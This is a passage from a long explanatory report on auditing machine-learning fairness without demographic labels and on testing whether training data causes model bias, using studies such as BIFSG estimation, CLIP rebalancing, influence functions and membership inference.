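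When the researchers ran the regression on the actual premiums with estimated race, however, the gap was 3.421, larger than the true one:

| Difference from White voters | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.655 | 1.712 | 3.421 |
| Hispanic | 3.546 | 2.524 | 3.323 |
| Asian | 2.041 | 1.677 | 1.765 |
| Other | 2.533 | 1.330 | 2.928 |

The calculation for mixing assumes that a mislabeled person pays the average premium of their true group, but BIFSG's errors depend on where people live. It tends to assign people to the most common group in their ZIP code, so a Black voter in a mostly White area is more likely to be labeled White. If premiums are also lower there, the label "Black" partly reflects living in an area with higher premiums. Chen and colleagues found the same problem with the likeliest-group method.

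A second analysis supports this explanation. Errors in the counts of Black and White voters were larger in ZIP codes whose racial makeup differed more from the state's. After the researchers accounted for racial makeup and for local income, poverty and unemployment, the remaining errors were still correlated with the part of the premium that race did not explain.

Controlling for other factors did not remove the distortion in the gap between Black and White voters. With age and sex held constant, the gap was 2.550 using self-reported race and 3.263 using estimated race. Adding the three local economic measures reduced these figures to 1.736 and 2.272. The estimated gap was about 30% too large in both cases, although the controls brought the Asian and Hispanic estimates close to the true ones.

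Xin and colleagues also prove that mislabeling reduces the spread between groups if each group keeps its total size and the errors in each direction balance. They describe the errors between Black and White voters as comparatively balanced, but 70% more Black voters were labeled White than White voters were labeled Black. The proof's assumptions therefore hold only loosely for these data, though the mixing formula does not depend on the proof.

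Premiums in this dataset vary only by ZIP code, age and sex, so errors linked to address have an unusually strong effect. For an outcome that depends less on where people live, using estimated race might inflate the gap less, or understate it. The study is strong evidence that a good overall match rate does not make estimated race a safe replacement for true race, but it does not give auditors a correction factor to apply elsewhere.

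### What a small labeled sample adds

Collecting true labels for even a few people can narrow the range considerably. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues combine BISG estimates for everyone with true labels for a small random subset. They use the estimates to calculate the weighted gap described above and the slope of a line that predicts the outcome from each person's estimated probability of belonging to a group.

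The true gap lies between these two figures if two conditions hold. In the earlier example with areas of 95 Blue and 5 Green applicants and the reverse, the conditions are:

- Within each area, Blue applicants tend to get more approvals than Green ones.
- Within each group, people in the mostly Blue area tend to get more approvals than people in the mostly Green one.

The weighted gap in this example is 36 points. The approval rate is 80% where the probability of being Blue is 0.95 and 40% where it is 0.05, so the slope is 40/0.9, or about 44 points. If both conditions hold, the true gap is between 36 and 44 points, a much narrower range than the 30 to 50 points possible without them. If both are reversed, the weighted gap becomes the upper bound and the slope the lower bound. The auditor uses the labeled people to check which case applies.

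The researchers tested this on a model that predicts who will vote, using records of 150,000 voters from each of six southern states but the true race of only 1,500 per state. Their ranges contained the true gap in every test, allowing for sampling error. The ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues, and at best 5.5 times narrower. They were almost always narrow enough to show which group had the advantage, whereas the older method's ranges ran from about −50 to 50 points. On a smaller dataset about reoffending, with half of 1,226 people labeled, the new ranges were 1.7 times narrower on average.

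This comparison somewhat favors the new method because the older one uses no labeled people. An auditor with labels for 1,500 randomly chosen voters could also ignore BISG and compare the groups directly. If a third of those voters were Black, the estimated turnout gap would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This direct estimate doesn't depend on conditions about covariances, but it becomes imprecise for small groups and for measures, such as the true positive rate, that use only part of the sample. Both approaches can fail if the labeled people are volunteers who differ from everyone else.

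Sometimes an auditor knows the groups but lacks the outcomes. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) audited a model that identifies depression from hospital records. They knew every patient's race and sex, but clinicians had read the charts of only 416 patients to determine who was depressed. The other 26,925 patients had no depression label.

Their method uses the 416 patients to fit a separate equation for each group, which estimates the probability of depression from the model's score and facts such as age, marital status and insurance. It then uses these equations to estimate the missing diagnoses and averages the results over the large unlabeled set. Compared with using the 416 patients alone, this reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by up to 64%. The largest reduction is roughly what labeling 2.75 times as many patients would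 achieve, and it makes the margin of error about 40% smaller. For some measures, the reduction was slight.

The extra precision changed one of the audit's conclusions. Using only labeled patients, the researchers found that the model was 8.5 points more accurate for non-White patients than for White ones (95% range −0.6 to 17.6). With their method, the difference was 9.0 points (95% range 0.5 to 17.4). Only the second range excludes zero, but this is modest evidence of a real difference because the two ranges are so similar and the researchers tested many measures. The method also assumes that clinicians labeled a random sample of patients, which isn't true when doctors choose whom to test.

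### Do missing labels change the recommended fix?

Audits often compare several ways of making a model fairer and recommend one. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested whether hiding race and sex labels changes that recommendation. The models predicted outcomes such as income and employment from US census survey data. The options in each simulated audit were ordinary training and four alternatives, including giving some groups' records more weight and using different decision cutoffs for different groups.

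Hiding some or all of the labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. Even with every label present, rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed the recommendation more often, in 53.8% of comparisons. The seed determines random steps such as which records the program samples.

Recommendations changed more often with fewer labels, from 20.1% of the time when 80% of labels remained to 60.2% when none did. The 60.2% figure is partly an artifact because, without group labels, two of the methods become identical to ordinary training. The program broke ties between them alphabetically and counted a change of name as a change of recommendation. Treating the identical methods as one reduces the rate to 43.7%.

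Tomar hid the group labels only from the methods that try to make a model fairer, and used the true labels to measure the gaps and choose the winner. An auditor without labels could do neither, so these results do not show that an auditor can manage without them. The two headline rates are also not strictly comparable, because the reruns drew new samples of records while the comparisons with hidden labels used the same records. Tomar notes that a rerun on fixed records would probably give a lower baseline.

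Auditors should rerun an audit before blaming missing data for an unstable result. The study also shows why audits should examine combinations of groups. Using different cutoffs for different groups often narrowed the gap by race or by sex, but in 94.2% of those cases it made things worse for some combination of the two, such as by lowering the worst group's accuracy. Ordinary reruns did the same in 55.0% of cases. Using different cutoffs also reduced overall accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, so much of the apparent gain in equality came from making the model worse for everyone.

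### Training for the worst-off group without group labels

Developers can also try to protect groups they cannot identify. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) starts with a feedback loop. If a speech recognizer works badly for people with one accent, they stop using it, the developer collects less of their speech, and the next version works even worse for them.

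Their method, distributionally robust optimization, trains the model for the worst case among all groups above a minimum size. Suppose a model's errors on ten people include 0.9 and 0.7, and the other eight errors are smaller. Any group that makes up at least 20% of these people has an average error of at most 0.8, whoever its members are. Reducing the average of the largest errors therefore protects every group of that size. The version that Hashimoto and colleagues use minimizes

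C √E[max(ℓ − η, 0)²] + η,

where ℓ is the error on one record and η is a cutoff that training also adjusts. Records with errors below η have no direct effect, and large errors count disproportionately. C is larger when the developer wants to protect smaller groups. In a test with a program that suggests the next words as people type, the method made users from the minority group more satisfied.

The records with the largest errors may not belong to any disadvantaged group. Some may simply have wrong target labels, and a model that concentrates on them learns from those wrong labels. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues address this problem by training a second model alongside the main one to give more weight to the kinds of records on which the main model does badly. The second model can use only each record's features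 and target label, so it can raise the weight of a recognizable kind of person but has difficulty singling out scattered errors. This improved results for the worst-off group on several datasets. It should help least where the features reveal little about group membership, and it offers no protection if one group's target labels are consistently wrong.

A later method, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), still needs some group labels. It trains a model, finds the training records the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those records. Across four image and text tasks, this closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and a method that uses every group label. The researchers used a small set of group-labeled records to choose settings such as the amount of extra weight. Without such a set, a developer has no direct way to tell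 which settings help the worst-off group.

Elzayn and colleagues used a labeled subset during training as well. They trained models on Florida voter records with a limit on the gap between Black voters and others, using true race for 1% of the records and estimates for the rest. Their method met its target in all 12 tests, while training on the labeled 1% alone met it in none. Accuracy fell as the limit became stricter, so a developer would still have to decide how much accuracy to give up.

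## How to test whether the data caused a model's bias

A correlation between a corpus and a model, such as the one that Girrbach and colleagues found for LAION-400M and CLIP, does not prove that the data caused the model's bias. To show cause, a researcher has to change the data, keep everything else the same and see whether the bias changes. Few people can do this with a large model, and the tests open to everyone else answer weaker questions:

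| Access | Test | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data, and the means to retrain | Change the data and train again | Does this change alter the bias? |
| Data and the trained model | Estimate each document's influence | Which documents probably contributed? |
| Model only | Membership inference | Was this text probably in the data? |
| Model only | Comparison of outputs | Does the model treat groups differently? |

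### Rebalancing CLIP's training data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-caption pairs from the web. A typical run used 64 of Google's TPU v2 chips for 1.3 days, or about 2,000 chip-hours.

The researchers measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a tendency to favor "man" over "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of either. Association bias is a tendency to link an occupation with one sex. To reduce both, their algorithm gives each image-caption pair a probability of staying in the dataset, chosen so that the sexes appear equally often and sex no longer correlates with occupation. If 80 of 100 pictures of pilots show men, it could keep all 20 pictures of women and a quarter of those of men. It kept about 90% of the pairs. The data had no group labels, so the researchers inferred sex and occupation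 with an image classifier and a word search of the captions.

Balancing reduced both kinds of bias. The researchers also tried removing correlations between sex and 42 objects, such as briefcases and tools, because a model might link pilots with men through the machinery in a cockpit. This reduced representation bias further but left more association bias than balancing alone, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

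In a larger test, they trained a newer type of model on 10 billion pairs that had also passed a quality filter. They showed it one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person was, say, a nurse. The table gives the gap between how often it chose each sex, for the most skewed occupation:

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
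| UTKFace | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| MIAP | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one sex about 69% of the time. With balanced data, it still did so 65% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the data caused part of the bias, but between 72% and 88% of each gap remained. Some of the remaining bias may come from visual cues that the researchers did not balance, or from mistakes in the inferred labels.

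Balancing also unintentionally removed many pictures of people, which improved the smaller models' recognition of objects but made them worse at matching pictures with captions. The researchers got the same effect by deleting pictures of people at random. They used this control only to explain the change in accuracy, so having fewer pictures of people may also account for some of the drop in bias. In the larger test, balancing slightly improved both object recognition and caption matching.

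### Cheaper experiments on small language models

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) used a small language model trained on only 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Training it takes about 30 GPU-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so they could run controls that experiments on larger models often lack. Their bias score averages two tests in which a model chooses between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped wording.

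In one experiment, researchers added a copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, with the gendered words swapped. This enlarged the corpus by 59% and clearly reduced bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only a little, so the gain came mainly from the swapping, not repetition. Four runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

Trhlik and colleagues next deleted the 3.39% of sentences that software had classified as toxic or hateful. Bias fell significantly, and it fell less when they deleted an equal number of other sentences. They conclude that toxic text itself increases bias. But when they had another language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias barely fell. They suggest that the rewriting model introduced biases of its own. Alternatively, the toxic sentences may have mentioned women or minorities more often than the control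 sentences did, in which case deleting them would have reduced bias partly by removing those mentions.

### Telling a data effect from chance

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 existing language models, each with a billion parameters, that differ only in their training data. One set of five mixed two corpora, Dolma and DCLM-Baseline, in different proportions:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | Stereotyped choices on StereoSet |
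|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

The scores do not rise or fall steadily, and they span only 2.5 points. On the same test, the scores of ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random seeds spanned almost 3 points. Yahia and colleagues used one seed for each mixture, so these differences could be due to chance.

Variation between random seeds also makes Yahia and colleagues' filtering results hard to interpret. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality score raised bias on a second test by 3.70 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another, but changing only the seed produced a range of 3.94 points. Removing Reddit from Dolma brought gender scores closer to neutral on both tests but moved race scores in opposite directions. Yahia and colleagues conclude that the effects of data depend on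 the corpus and the type of bias. They may be right, but establishing this would require several seeds for each corpus.

### Checking a correction with paired job applications

Retraining can also appear to remove a bias when the test data contain the same bias. Sariola, Button and colleagues examined this in *The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), using records from an earlier experiment on age discrimination. The experimenters had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in the United States, varying the applicant's age while keeping qualifications comparable, so that a difference in callbacks would reflect age discrimination. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

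Sariola and colleagues trained programs to predict callbacks. They tried a common correction, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They also estimated how much age had affected each decision and used the estimates to "repair" the labels, removing callbacks from the younger applicants who had benefited most and adding callbacks for rejected older applicants until the rates were equal.

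The table shows how much more often a random forest, one type of program, wrongly selected younger applicants than older ones. A selection was wrong if the applicant's test label was "no callback".

| Training data | Test labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Callback rates equalized | Original | −3.1 points |
| Callback rates equalized | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

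The common correction seemed to have gone too far and favored older applicants when the program was tested against employers' own decisions. Testing against the repaired labels showed that the program still favored younger applicants, with a gap of 9.5 points for a neural network.

The sizes of these gaps are less certain than the general point. Equalizing the callback rates requires changing about 410 labels in each age group. If the predictions stay fixed, these changes could shift the gap by at most 5.5 points. The reported shift is 7.3 points, so something else must also have differed between the two tests. The repaired labels are also estimates from a model. A simpler check would be to compare how often the program selects younger and older applicants, which requires no callback labels because the résumés were otherwise equivalent.

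### Estimating influence without retraining

Someone with the data but little computing power might still want to know which documents made a model biased. Removing each document in turn and retraining would answer this, but a corpus of a billion documents would require a billion training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes a classical shortcut, which estimates what would happen if one document counted slightly more or less. If f is a measure of bias, removing document z from n documents changes it by approximately

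(1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

θ is the model's parameters, and L(z, θ) is its loss on the document z. Each ∇ shows how a quantity changes as the parameters change, and H measures how sharply the average loss curves. H has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need a billion billion entries. Practical methods therefore approximate H or leave it out.

In the earlier example of 100 sentences about nurses, 80 of them with "she", the model has one parameter, the probability of "she", which is 0.8. The formula predicts that removing one "she" sentence lowers it by 0.002, close to the true figure of 0.00202. But adding up the estimates for 50 such sentences predicts a fall to 0.7, while retraining would give 30/50, or 0.6. The estimates become unreliable when many documents change at once, as they usually do when someone corrects a corpus.

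The most direct evidence on group bias comes from word embeddings. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) used influence estimates to choose which articles to remove from a New York Times corpus. Removing 0.07% of the articles could reverse the measured association between gender and other concepts. Counting co-occurrences would have missed some of the most influential articles. However, the effect came largely from a few rare words, such as "hers", whose positions a handful of documents can change. The experiment also measured bias with WEAT, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues later found to be a poor guide to bias in applications.

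Most tests of whether data caused a large language model's behavior concern behavior other than bias. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how well influence methods, which estimate each training example's effect on a model, could find them. They scored each method's ranking of the examples on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets about 0.01. On an 8-billion-parameter model, LESS, a leading influence method, scored 0.627, but this dropped to 0.372 when the harmless set included look-alikes, such as polite refusals of toxic requests. The score of WildGuard, a classifier that uses only the text, went from 0.827 to 0.817.

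That weakness would matter when searching for the sources of a stereotype, since an article criticizing the stereotype uses much of the same vocabulary. Still, removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining made the model safer, so the method found some text that contributed to the unsafe behavior.

### Tracing an output to training text

Tracing ranks the training documents that may have contributed to a particular output. Some methods rank documents by the words they share with the output or by how similar the model's internal representations of the two are. Others compare gradients, the changes to the model's parameters that would make each text more likely. If a document and the output have similar gradients, training on the document probably made the output more likely.

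Jiao and colleagues tested this with false facts, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google in the training text, so that matching words would not be enough to find the supporting texts. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best gradient method placed 62.6% of the supporting texts among its top 50 results. Comparing internal representations found 62.5%, and matching words found 31.3%. A stereotype is harder to trace than a fact because a model can learn it from thousands of sentences that each mention a male engineer without stating the stereotype.

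*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports strong agreement between its estimates and the results of retraining from scratch, for both factual and stylistic outputs. Such checks take a lot of compute. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, retraining to validate the estimates took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. Both a company accused of training on racist forums and its critics could do this.

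### Guessing what was in the training data

When a developer has not disclosed a model's training data, outsiders can try membership inference, which means using the model to guess whether the data included a given text. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to be slightly better at predicting text they were trained on.

Membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in a model's training data, barely works on large corpora. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that most results were hardly better than guessing. One reason is that the models had seen each text only a few times among a vast number of others. Another is that included and excluded texts can overlap, since a news article left out of a corpus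 may share whole paragraphs with one that is in it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried a much more powerful method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of documents, so that about half the models were trained on any given document. They then checked whether the target model's loss on the document was more like the losses of the models trained on it or those of the other models. Across all their experiments, they trained more than 4,000 reference models.

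When models saw each document once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC for detecting training documents stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with about a billion. Repetition made documents easier to detect. Training a small model twice on half the data raised its AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Hayes and colleagues discount earlier reports of about 0.8 because those tests compared training documents with ones written after the model's cutoff date, so a method could succeed by recognizing newer topics.

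Testing many documents together works better than testing one at a time, as *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues. If one document gives an AUC of 0.55, averaging the scores of 100 independent documents could raise it to about 0.90, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. An auditor might therefore detect a whole forum more easily than a single post. But most methods need the model's full output probabilities, which companies usually do not provide. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only the text the model generates. Even proof that a model trained on a sexist forum would not show that the forum caused its sexism.

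### What outputs alone can establish

Comparing outputs can show that a model treats groups differently and which part of the input causes the difference. Hofmann and colleagues changed only the dialect of a tweet and the model's judgment changed, so the dialect was the cause. But this comparison does not show where the model learned to respond that way. It could have learned it from web pages, fine-tuning examples or the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

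Chance in training can also affect how biased a model appears. Yahia and colleagues' ten models had identical training data, but some of their scores varied so widely that an auditor who saw only the two extremes might guess that one had trained on much more prejudiced text. The source of a bias matters when someone has to decide which data to change, but for many purposes it is unimportant. For example, a bank whose model wrongly rejects more Green applicants has to fix it whatever the cause.

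### Do results from small models carry over?

Almost all the retraining evidence comes from models far smaller than those people use, but the results may carry over to larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on the predictions of large models and of models up to 175 times smaller, even when the small models were no more accurate than guessing. The effects on models 370 times smaller were a poor predictor of the effects on large ones. The study examined predictions in general, not differences between groups.

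Trhlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.981 between their small model and BERT in how bias and language ability changed under various corrections. This is weaker support than it sounds, because it rests on only about eight corrections and is calculated from the combination of the two measures that correlates best. The researchers also applied all the corrections to models that were already pretrained, so the correlation does not directly test whether changing the pretraining data affects both models in the same way. BERT is also tiny by current standards. The researchers recommend using small models to find promising methods, which developers should then confirm on larger ones.

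### Correcting the data or the model

For a model that makes one kind of decision, correcting the model can work better. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared their balancing algorithm with other methods on two standard datasets. "Gap" is the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points:

| Correction | Income: gap | Income: errors | Credit default: gap | Credit default: errors |
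|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 14.5% | 2.1 | 17.5% |
| Balance the data | 9.1 | 15.6% | 1.2 | 17.9% |
| Add a fairness rule to training | 1.0 | 16.4% | 1.4 | 17.9% |
| Adjust the cutoffs afterward | 0.9 | 19.9% | 0.7 | 18.3% |

On income, both corrections to the model nearly closed the gap. Balancing the data only halved it but caused fewer errors. On credit, where the gap was small to begin with, the methods differed little.

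A general-purpose model has no single decision to adjust, and its associations are hard to remove once it has learned them. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) switched off individual internal features linked to stereotypes, but switching off any one of them reduced the likelihood of stereotyped sentences by at most 2.38%. Yahia and colleagues copied internal activity between pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions and found that it affected stereotyped preferences in much the same way in both. They conclude that developers need to intervene during pretraining. However, they studied ordinary instruction and preference training, and its failure to remove stereotypes does not show that later training designed to remove them would also fail.

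The CLIP experiments suggest that the best time to balance the data depends on the kind of bias. When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues switched to balanced data for only the last 10% of training, representation bias fell sharply, so a developer could correct it late and cheaply. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last. To weaken the link between women and nursing, a developer would therefore do best to balance the data from the start, which would mean paying to retrain an existing model.
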